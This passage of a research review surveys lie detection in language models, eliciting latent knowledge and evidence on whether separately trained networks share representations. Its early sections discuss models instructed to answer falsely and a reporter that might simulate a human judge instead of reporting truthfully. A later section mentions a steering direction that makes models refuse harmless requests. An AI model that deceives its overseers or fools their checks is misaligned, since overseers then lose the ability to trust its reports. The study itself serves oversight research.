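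A simpler check is to ask again in another context. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), two language models followed an instruction to answer falsely. When shown the same answers in a fresh conversation without the instruction, the models put 97 to 100 percent of those answers in the lowest category of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) builds on this idea to define a model's *default belief* as what the model consistently answers as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie.

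This definition works well for facts that a model states freely, but it cannot reveal something the model would deny in every conversation. It also leaves role-play unclear. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether a model that speaks as a character is lying, has changed its belief or is only acting. A probe may not settle this either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

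### Questions without a correct translation

The direct translator can exist only if the predictor's variables determine the answers to the judge's questions. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so their theorem applies even when the two share an ontology. They concede that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the judge's variable matched nothing in the agent's model.

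Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting the problem to questions that the judge already understands and that someone who knew what had happened could answer unambiguously. Suppose a predictor represents the world as constantly changing fields, and its owner asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. The predictor may have no concept of a lasting object, but "yes" is correct if the chair looks the same because nobody has touched it. If someone has swapped it for a replica, "nothing has happened to it" is plainly false.

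They apply the same approach to a judge who believes that bad air, or *miasma*, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, the reporter should say there was miasma, because the virus produces the pattern of illness that the judge uses "miasma" to explain. If a poisoner chose the ten victims from the guest list, the reporter should say there was no miasma. This keeps the judge's explanations roughly in line with events but may not help the judge decide what to do. A judge who hears there was miasma may clear away the rotting rubbish outside and let the infected guests go on mingling.

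Christiano and colleagues accept such limits because they think narrow questions may be enough for safety. If people are clearly alive, healthy and free to go on learning, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves, and if it becomes unclear whether they are, something has already gone wrong. This works only if the reporter recognises when a question has become ambiguous, and a human simulator would do so only where people would notice the ambiguity themselves. The judge also can't always tell in advance which questions are safe to ask, since even "Has the mass in the box changed?" would have seemed unambiguous to any Newtonian.

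## Whether separately trained networks come to represent the world alike

A penalty on complexity favours a truthful reporter only if the predictor's concepts are close to the judge's. Researchers can partly test how close they are likely to be by training two networks separately, showing both the same items and comparing their activation vectors. If networks with different designs and training data organised the items in the same way, a judge would have some reason to expect a successor to do so too.

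Researchers compare how the items relate to one another within each network. They don't compare the vectors number by number, because the seventeenth number in one network has no connection with the seventeenth in another.

### Three measures of similarity

Suppose an image network processes pictures of five things and a text network processes their captions. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each network output one number per item, so its items lie on a line.

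| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Text network | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all $m$ items:

$$\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|,$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in network A. Take $k=1$. In both networks the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the wolf's is the dog, and the bus and the car are nearest to each other. But the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the image network and the cat in the text network. The networks agree on four items out of five, so the overlap is 0.8. If the text network's neighbours were random, each item would have one chance in four of a match, and the expected overlap would be 0.25.

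*Spanning-tree overlap* compares the shortest sets of links that join all the items together. Five items need four links. The image network's tree consists of dog–wolf, cat–dog, bus–car and wolf–bus, and the text network's consists of cat–dog, bus–car, dog–wolf and cat–car. They share three, so the overlap is 3/4. In general it is

$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{m-1},$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of links.

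*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, also takes account of how far apart the items are. One subtracts the network's average vector from every item's vector. For each pair of items $i$ and $j$, one then multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products, which gives a table of similarities, $A_{ij}$ for one network and $B_{ij}$ for the other. CKA measures how nearly proportional the two tables are:

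$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}.$$

The five items give a CKA of about 0.67. If the text network put the car at 100 and the bus at 102, its nearest neighbours and its tree would stay the same, and the two networks would still represent the dog differently. But CKA would rise to about 0.89, because the gap between animals and vehicles would outweigh all the other differences.

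### The Platonic hypothesis and the problem of chance

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision networks and the captions to language models, neither of which had learned from the other. They then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was greater for better language models.

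The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with one language model and one vision network and found an overlap of 0.135. Chance would give about 0.01, so the resemblance was real, but the two networks shared only one or two of every ten neighbours.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of the upward trend came from the size of the networks. Unrelated networks with long activation vectors get a positive CKA by chance, and this score grows as the vectors get longer relative to the number of items. Depth also raises the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, while a 12-layer network and an 80-layer network give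 960.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image has the wrong one, and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they have a threshold, $\tau$, that unrelated items exceed only about 5 percent of the time. A raw score $s$ with a maximum of 1 then becomes

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They also found that the networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks converge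 on shared local neighbourhoods.

### More items and stricter tests

How close an item's nearest neighbours are depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to as many as 15 million captioned images, a vision network could find a car in the same pose, while a language model could find a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

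Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections, so overlap does not inevitably fall as a collection grows. The overlap between images and text also held steady as the collection grew if the neighbourhood was always 1 percent of it. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

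Poor captions might have caused this, since a short caption leaves out most of the picture. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Even with captions that long, when the researchers ranked all the distances between items, the agreement between vision and language was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between good vision networks. Measured by CKA, it was 83 to 92 percent. The three strongest directions of variation accounted for about 80 percent of the CKA score, so most of that apparent agreement concerned a few very broad distinctions.

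You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected to the word "local" for another reason. CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, because it looks at the whole collection and it also takes distances into account. They used spanning trees to look at the whole collection without regard to distance. Tree overlap survived calibration for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with the models' size. They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length:

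$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{t}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two lengths, each divided by a typical distance in its own network. At $t=0.1$, a link that is 10 percent longer in one network than in the other keeps about 39 percent of its weight, and at $t=0.01$ it keeps almost none. Tree overlap fell to 35 percent of its original value at the first setting and 5.5 percent at the second, and neighbour overlap fell to 39 and 5.8 percent. Some fall was bound to happen under a stricter test. It is more telling that the advantage of larger models shrank too. You and colleagues concluded that the networks converge on which items go together, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

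### Why the studies disagree

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the four groups reached different conclusions mostly because they applied tests of different strength. If two networks agree exactly on all distances, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every nearest neighbour and every link of the spanning tree. The reverse does not hold. Shi and colleagues arrange such tests in a lattice, with stronger tests above weaker ones, and put neighbours and trees on separate branches because neither determines the other. Their *lattice representation hypothesis* is that the whole set of tests two networks pass describes what they share. The original hypothesis claimed agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it came from tests of nearest neighbours, near the bottom.

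The spanning tree gives less evidence of agreement on global structure than it seemed to, because it includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the example with the dog and the wolf were of this kind, as were about 88 percent of the shared links in the real networks. Only the few remaining links are evidence of global agreement, and Shi and colleagues could not establish that agreement on these rises with size.

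Calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one if the highest chance level grows faster than the best score as models get larger. This can happen because the chance level of CKA is highest in layers whose vectors vary in many directions, and these may not be the layers that match best. Shi and colleagues measured trends by rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger model always scores higher and −1 if it always scores lower.

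| Family of language models | Trend in CKA before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 figures come from only three model sizes, too few to show a statistically significant trend in either direction. But when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four families. Gröger and colleagues' result therefore doesn't support global convergence, but it is only weak evidence against it.

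A more worrying finding is that evidence for larger models converging can depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before comparing the networks. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the finer scale of the test. They are right, but this does little to support the Platonic hypothesis. Two identical representations would agree at every scale, and pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting points kept nearly the same overlap as the collection grew. The fine scale often matters most for a judge, who may have to tell a real diamond from a good imitation when the two are close neighbours in almost any collection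 of objects.

### Theorems and their assumptions

Several results from October 2026 give conditions under which separately trained networks must represent the world alike. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) considers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of related views, such as two photographs of one scene. It is trained to give both views the same vector while keeping its vectors as a whole spread out, which prevents it from giving every input the same vector.

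Under certain conditions, a JEPA trained on images and another trained on captions will provably learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. If every image and every caption determines the state of the world, and the training pairs link the same states equally often in both data sets, then the two networks are solving the same problem with different inputs. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, and both networks find it, their representations must agree.

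When the pairs differ, the theory gives a bound. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be tables of how strongly each data set links every two states, and let $\delta$ measure how clearly the patterns that the network has room for stand out from the next one. After the best rotation, the typical distance between the two representations is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\|K_1-K_2\|,$$

where the last factor is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the tables. With a $\delta$ of 0.1, a difference of only 0.05 allows a distance of 1.41. For representations with one dimension, that is as far apart as the two can be, so the bound guarantees nothing. In 300 random simulated worlds, however, the actual distance was never more than 18 percent of the bound.

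Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objected that the problem usually has many best solutions if both views in a pair always show the same state. Suppose the world has three equally likely scenes, a kitchen, a bathroom and a beach, and each network describes each scene with one number. One network might use 1, −1 and 0, and another 1, 1 and −2, with both sets rescaled to the same spread. Both networks give two views of the same scene the same number, so both are perfect solutions. But the first puts the kitchen and the bathroom at opposite ends, while the second gives them the same number. In Li's larger example, with 60 states and eight numbers to describe each, the perfect solutions form a 436-dimensional set, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions.

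Balestriero and LeCun's theorem remains substantive if some pairs link different scenes, such as a kitchen and a bathroom in the same house. The second network's solution is then better than the first's. But the result now depends on such links being equally common in both data sets, which reflects how people collected the data as much as it reflects the world. Balestriero and LeCun also acknowledge that a caption describes only part of what is in a photograph, so real captions violate the assumption that every view determines the state.

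Their experiments support the practical part of the argument. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of descriptions of the same image, reached a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with a standard vision network. The best ordinary language model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. The choice of training pairs matters, but even at 0.184 the networks shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours, in the small collection where agreement is easiest.

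Better agreement can also make a network less useful. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, built a small task in which the next symbol depended on both the scene and a detail of how someone had described it. A JEPA mostly discarded the detail because paired views did not share it. Its vectors matched the scene more closely than those of a network trained to predict the next symbol, but a linear predictor using them had a loss of 0.674, compared with 0.387 for the other network. Xu also proved that under some softer versions of the requirement that vectors stay spread out, every optimal solution keeps details that the views do not share, so agreement fails even with ideal pairs.

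Other kinds of network can fail to agree for more mundane reasons. A network can multiply one of its internal numbers by ten and divide by ten in the next layer, which changes the distances between items but none of its outputs. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, ordinary training leaves this kind of stretching as the random starting point set it. None of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances, and more data did not help. A mild penalty on large weights made agreement reliable. Shi and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised setting, two networks with different training objectives would eventually agree on the order of all distances. In a test with eight items, however, agreement became reliable only at around 17 billion examples. When they trained real image networks on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs failed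 the test even for nearest neighbours.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why networks trained on different languages develop similar representations. They generated pairs of artificial languages in which a tree of hidden choices produces each sentence. The upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, follow the same rules in both languages, while the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and grammar, follow different rules. Although each network was trained on only one language, a sentence in one network and its translation in the other had similar neighbouring sentences, mostly in the middle layers. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels.

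Doshi and colleagues distinguish this from *alignment*, in which the same directions in the vectors carry the same information, so that a probe trained on one language works on the other. Within a single network that learned both languages, alignment appeared only when sentences that mixed the two were common enough. Nothing comparable would make the directions match in two networks trained separately. A judge would still need a map to translate between them. Such a map is usually fitted to items that both networks have seen, though *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) studies when the geometry alone determines it.

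### A common world or common data

The Platonic explanation of these similarities is that the world has a structure that any good predictor has to discover. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives this some support for concepts that leave redundant traces. The rival explanation is that the networks have similar designs and training methods, and learn from photographs and texts made by people, who chose what to record and how to describe it.

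Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained networks share much of their structure but deny that this reveals a fundamental level of reality. They suggest that the shared structure could come from the learning algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people collect all their data. They also review an experiment in which people and macaques looked at the same 92 pictures. To some degree, pictures that produced similar brain activity in one species also did so in the other. Human language cannot explain this match, but the two species have a common ancestor and similar eyes, so it does not clearly show that different minds discover the same world.

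The experiments on artificial languages show that two networks can converge even when their training data has no sentences in common, as long as the sentences come from a common source. They do not favour either explanation, because in real text that source could be the world or the way people think about it. Liu and colleagues' orbit networks are harder to explain either way, since changing the number of earlier positions they were given was enough to make some represent ellipses and others forces. Design can also matter, as in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), where world-models built on transformer vision networks became more alike as they trained, while one built on an older type of network did not.

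Separating the explanations would require varying the world and the human contribution independently. Researchers could train one network on captioned photographs and another on unselected, unlabelled radar or sonar recordings of the same places. The two should grow more alike as each predicts better if a common world causes convergence. If common data causes it, the similarity should stay low or rise only when people choose the recordings used to train the second network. Researchers could also run the opposite experiment, simulating worlds with different laws and describing them all in the same human categories. If networks trained in different worlds still converged, the categories would be responsible.

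Networks that predict the behaviour of atoms come closest to the first of these experiments, because they learn from physical calculations rather than from pictures and captions. Shi and colleagues report that the results so far conflict. One group compared features averaged over whole structures and found strong agreement between two well-known models. Another compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap between neighbours. The groups also used different data and measures, so nobody yet knows whether the models share only coarse features or something else explains the difference.

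Which explanation is right matters most for a successor that goes beyond human data. Both explanations give a judge reason to expect the same broad categories in a successor that learned from human pictures and text, but only the common-world explanation does so for one that learned mainly from its own sensors or experiments.

### What a similarity score tells a judge

A high score means that two networks resemble each other on average over a particular set of items. Suppose a judge compares its own representation with the successor's on 1,000 items, ten of which involve diamonds. If the two representations share every neighbour for the other 990 items and none for the ten diamond items, the overlap is 0.99. CKA can be even less sensitive to the disagreement, since a few broad distinctions may dominate the score.

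The judge can reduce this problem by choosing items near the distinction that matters, such as genuine diamonds, imitations and empty pedestals, and looking at each item's neighbours separately. It would be a good sign if the successor represented a genuine diamond in the vault as close to other genuine diamonds and far from an imitation that looks the same on camera. But the judge has to supply the examples, so this check cannot cover kinds of tampering the judge has never thought of.

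A low score is not good evidence that translation is impossible, either. Suppose the text network in the first example gave each item a second number, the length of its caption, on a scale large enough to dominate the distances between items. An item's nearest neighbours would then mostly be those with captions of similar length, and the overlap with the image network could fall to the level of chance. A linear map could still read the first number exactly as before. A successor that knows more than the judge may well keep the judge's concept intact in the same way, among many details that the judge does not represent.

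## Reading and translating concepts between separately trained networks

A similarity score cannot show whether a particular concept survives in another network. To find out, a judge has to look for the concept there or translate it. The methods differ mainly in what they require. Probing needs inputs the judge has labelled, while the most recent methods translate between two networks that have never processed the same input.

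### Carrying a probe across

A judge with a network of its own can train a probe on that network and transfer it to the successor without labelled inputs for the successor. The transfer only requires both networks to process the same text, which may be unrelated to the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried this with three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from different families. They ran each pair of models, A and B, on 12,800 whole and half sentences from Wikipedia and fitted a linear map $M$ from B's activation vectors to A's. A's probe gives a vector $h_A$ the score $w_A\cdot h_A$. Putting B's translated vector in its place gives

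$$w_A\cdot(Mh_B)=(M^{\top}w_A)\cdot h_B,$$

so the carried probe is just a new list of weights, $M^{\top}w_A$, for B's own vectors.

The models' own best probes for true answers and for positive reviews had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the AUROC above 0.5, so a carried version of a 0.97 probe might score about 0.90. Sadeghi and Becker warn that scores this close to the maximum hide differences. The carried probes kept only 65 to 79 percent of the separation between the two classes.

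### Joining the layers of two networks

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers join the first layers of network $f$ to the last layers of network $g$ with a trainable map $T$, which gives $g_{\text{last}}\circ T\circ f_{\text{first}}$. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), $T$ is usually required to be flexible enough to convert one format into the other, but not so flexible that it adds abilities of its own. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, credits Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi (2015) and Yamini Bansal and colleagues (2021) with showing that a linear map is often enough.

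Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together language models of different sizes from the same family. They trained each map between two models only to reproduce one model's activation vectors from the other's on the same text. The table shows their results for two GPT-2 models. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.

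| First layers | Last layers | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 3.07 | 22 |
| Medium | Medium | 2.77 | 16 |
| Small | Medium | 3.08 | 22 |
| Medium | Small | 3.35 | 29 |

The small model's first layers joined to the medium model's last layers predicted no better than the small model alone. Joining the medium model's first layers to the small model's last layers resembles a judge that translates a more capable successor's state into its own terms and reasons from there. This combination predicted worse than either model alone, and the same happened with two Gemma models. The first layers of the 9-billion-parameter model joined to the last layers of the 2-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.73, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone. Some of the increase may come from imperfect maps between the models, but a judge's maps would be imperfect too.

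A successful stitch used to count as evidence that two networks represent similar information. *Model Stitching* (2023) raised early doubts by reporting successful stitches between layers that its author had not expected to match. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) then showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that the inference fails. They stitched together networks with very different biases, and networks trained for different tasks on different kinds of data. They even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers.

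Noise could pass the stitching test if each digit from 0 to 9 had its own cluster of random vectors. A stitching layer trained on the correct labels only has to send the cluster for 7 to some vector that the remaining layers classify as a 7. Chen and colleagues' maps had a harder task, because reproducing the other network's vector for a particular handwritten 7 requires information about that 7 that the noise does not contain.

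Matching the vectors doesn't guarantee that the concepts match. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this failure to ordinary stitching, which ignores what each network is insensitive to. Suppose one network recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. On photographs of cows in fields, a map can convert the first network's "shape" into the second's "grass" almost perfectly. To see the difference, the judge has to think of testing a picture that separates the two, such as a cow on a beach.

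### Locating an item by shared landmarks

Relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, need fewer shared inputs and no trained map. One chooses a set of reference items, called anchors, and runs both networks on them. One then describes any other item $z$ by its similarity to each anchor:

$$r(z)=\big[\text{sim}(E(z),E(a_1)),\dots,\text{sim}(E(z),E(a_k))\big],$$

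where $E$ is a network's representation and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0), a bus as (0, 1) and a truck as (0.6, 0.8). With the cat and the bus as anchors, the truck's relative representation is its cosine with each anchor, (0.6, 0.8). A second network has the same vectors rotated counterclockwise by 90 degrees and doubled in length, so the cat is at (0, 2), the bus at (−2, 0) and the truck at (−1.6, 1.2). The truck's cosines with the anchors are still 0.6 and 0.8, so a component that reads relative representations would work with either network.

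But if a third network has the same vectors as the first, except with the second number tripled, the truck moves to (0.6, 2.4) and its cosines become about 0.24 and 0.97. A linear map would undo the change, so no information has been lost, but the relative representations no longer match. The method therefore depends on the angles between vectors being the same in both networks, and in separately trained networks they are only approximately the same.

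### Translating without any matched items

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used no shared inputs. They worked with embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of these vectors without the texts or the model that produced them. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the format of a model the attacker does have.

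It consists of several small neural networks. An *input adapter* for each embedding model, $A_1$ or $A_2$, converts its vectors into a shared space. A common *backbone*, $T$, processes them there, and an *output adapter*, $B_1$ or $B_2$, converts the result into one model's format. Translation from the first model to the second is therefore

$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,$$

and translation in the other direction is $F_2=B_1\circ T\circ A_2$.

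Jha and colleagues trained these parts on vectors for two separate sets of a million short passages, one set for each model. The training combines four requirements:

- *Adversarial:* additional networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and to tell which model a vector in the shared space came from. The translator learns to make both impossible.
- *Reconstruction:* a vector that passes through the shared space and returns to its own model's format should not change.
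- *Cycle consistency:* translating a vector into the other format and back should recover it, so $F_2(F_1(x))\approx x$.
- *Vector space preservation:* translation should not change how similar two texts' vectors are to each other.

The adversarial requirement alone would allow a translator that gives every text the vector of some other text, as long as the translated vectors look realistic as a whole. Cycle consistency doesn't rule this out either, because translating back can undo the exchange. Putnam's exchange of the diamond and the egg passed a round-trip test for the same reason. Vector space preservation excludes most such exchanges because they would put similar texts far apart.

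To test the translations, Jha and colleagues ranked 8,192 real vectors from the target model by their closeness to each translated vector. A rank of 1 means the right text's vector was the closest, and random guessing gives an average rank of about 4,096. One baseline used the original vectors unchanged. Another, optimal transport, had an unfair advantage because it received the target model's vectors for the same texts and only had to match the two sets.

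| From | To | Right text first (vec2vec) | Mean rank, vec2vec | Mean rank, unchanged | Mean rank, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 99% | 1.19 | 4,169 | 2,774 |
| GTR | E5 | 84% | 2.88 | 4,083 | 3,888 |
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE | E5 | 99% | 5.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GTE, Stella and E5 all started from the same pretrained language model, BERT, and their vectors were nearly compatible before translation. Translating from GTE to E5 made the average rank worse. The evidence for vec2vec therefore comes from the 14 directed pairs with different starting models, where it ranked the right text first 82 to 100 percent of the time.

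The experiments also show why a judge should not trust a high cosine similarity. From Granite to GTE, vec2vec's translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the right vectors, and optimal transport's had 0.85. But the right vector's mean rank was 1.18 for vec2vec and 2,680 for optimal transport. One reason is that an embedding model's vectors share a large component, so even a wrong text's vector can be close to the right one.

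Each part of the training mattered. When Jha and colleagues removed vector space preservation from the translator between GTE and GTR, the mean rank rose from 2.64 to 4,197, which is no better than chance. Removing cycle consistency raised it to 3,941. The translator also needed many vectors. It still put the right text first 81 percent of the time with 50,000 vectors from GTE instead of a million, but only 1 percent of the time with 10,000.

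The translations worked less well on material unlike the Wikipedia passages used in training. On medical records, the translator from Granite to GTR ranked the right record first 60 percent of the time, but the one from GTR to E5 did so only 1 percent of the time, with a mean rank of 1,414. For translations to CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the mean rank ranged from 227 to 3,233. Even imperfect translations preserved some meaning. For some pairs of models, an existing tool for turning vectors back into text recovered information from as many as 80 percent of sampled company emails.

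Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs on a pair of unrelated models reached 80 percent accuracy within the allotted time. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, and they could recognise a good run because they had matched texts. A judge with no matched items would need another way to decide which translation to believe.

### A rotation instead of a neural network

Dar suspected that a linear map is enough to translate between such models. His method, mini-vec2vec, first divides each model's vectors into 20 clusters of similar texts. It then matches clusters across the two models by comparing how similar each model's clusters are to one another.

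For example, suppose one model has clusters about cats, dogs and law. The similarity is 0.9 between cats and dogs, 0.2 between dogs and law and 0.1 between cats and law. The other model has unlabelled clusters X, Y and Z, with similarities of 0.9 between X and Z, 0.2 between X and Y and 0.1 between Y and Z. X must be dogs, Y law and Z cats. If law were equally similar to cats and dogs, swapping cats and dogs would not change any of the numbers. Geometry can therefore determine a translation only where the similarities are asymmetric enough to rule out such swaps.

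Dar repeats the clustering 30 times, because any one attempt may go wrong, and uses the matched clusters as anchors for relative representations. Dar then provisionally pairs each vector in one model with the average of the 50 vectors in the other model that have the most similar relative representations. Dar finds the rotation that best aligns these pairs, applies it, finds better pairs and repeats. The final map is a weighted average of many such rotations.

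With 60,000 sentences instead of 2 million, this method put the right text first 96 to 100 percent of the time for every pair in Jha and colleagues' main experiment. The right text's mean rank was never above 1.10. The method took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and the method still failed on it occasionally, but even then it put the right text first about 90 percent of the time.

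Dar's result is the more informative of the two because a near-rotation can do hardly any computation, whereas a neural network that translates vectors might do a good deal. The relations that the near-rotation matches must therefore already be present in both models. However, all five models learned from text to perform the same kind of task, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input.

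### From one brain to another

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied Dar's method to people. Eight volunteers had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a separate encoder for each person to turn scans into vectors, so that repeated viewings of the same photograph gave similar vectors. They then looked for rotations that would map one person's vectors onto another's, using only photographs that no two volunteers had both seen.

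They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. After rotation, the right photograph had a mean rank of 2.70 in the other person's vectors, compared with 258 by chance, and came first 78 percent of the time. Combining the rotations so that everyone's vectors shared one space improved these figures to 2.11 and 82 percent. The best linear map fitted on up to 485 shared photographs reached 1.64 and 89 percent, so working without matched pairs reduced accuracy fairly little.

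Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also identified good translations without using matched items. They found ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and chose the most consistent set, in which translating from the first person to the second and then to the third gave nearly the same result as translating directly. A judge with several networks to translate between could use the same test. It would reveal random errors, but not a mistake that all the translations shared.

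The brain vectors all came from encoders with the same design and training objective, which may account for part of the agreement. The researchers also tried to predict each person's vectors from those of artificial networks, this time using matched photographs. The best near-rotation gave a mean rank of 13.33, and the best unrestricted linear map gave 5.86. Matching a network to a person was therefore harder than matching two people, even with matched photographs.

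### Steering one model with another's concept

Finding a concept in another network is easier than showing that the network uses it. *Steering* tests for use by adding a vector to the network's activations as it runs and observing how its behaviour changes. The vector is usually the network's average activation vector on examples with the concept minus its average on examples without it.

The best vector for steering may differ from the best probe. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is a sentence's length, plus 1 if the sentence is true, and the second is the length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). The way to make a false sentence count as true is to add (1, 0), the average difference between true and false sentences. Adding (1, −1) would also make the sentence count as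 shorter.

Sadeghi and Becker found that steering vectors transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. The transferred vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vector. The researchers' maps fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss.

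Earlier results were just as uneven. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reported that vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in a Llama model with 8 billion. Chen and colleagues used vectors from a smaller Gemma model to make a larger one answer in another language, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated vectors worked better than random ones in most layers but worse than the target model's own.

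Some apparent successes are hard to distinguish from no effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes Agarwal's test of 20 directed pairs of models. Translated vectors succeeded in 71.0 percent of cases, the models' own vectors in 68.0 percent and a baseline in 65.7 percent. The advantage of the translated vectors was not statistically significant. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) moved whole activation states between models of different designs. For three pairs, a learned map found the right state 45 to 50 percent of the time, but whether inserting that state changed the model's output as intended depended on the architecture.

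Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, offer the best explanation so far of why such attempts succeed or fail. They transferred concepts in both directions between 11 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 directed pairs. One concept was a *refusal direction*, which makes a model decline even harmless requests. Another was a direction that scores how correct an answer is, tested on science questions from ARC and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They derived the linear maps between models from unlabelled text. The table shows the transferred direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction.

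| Carried direction | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Relevant examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness, science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% |

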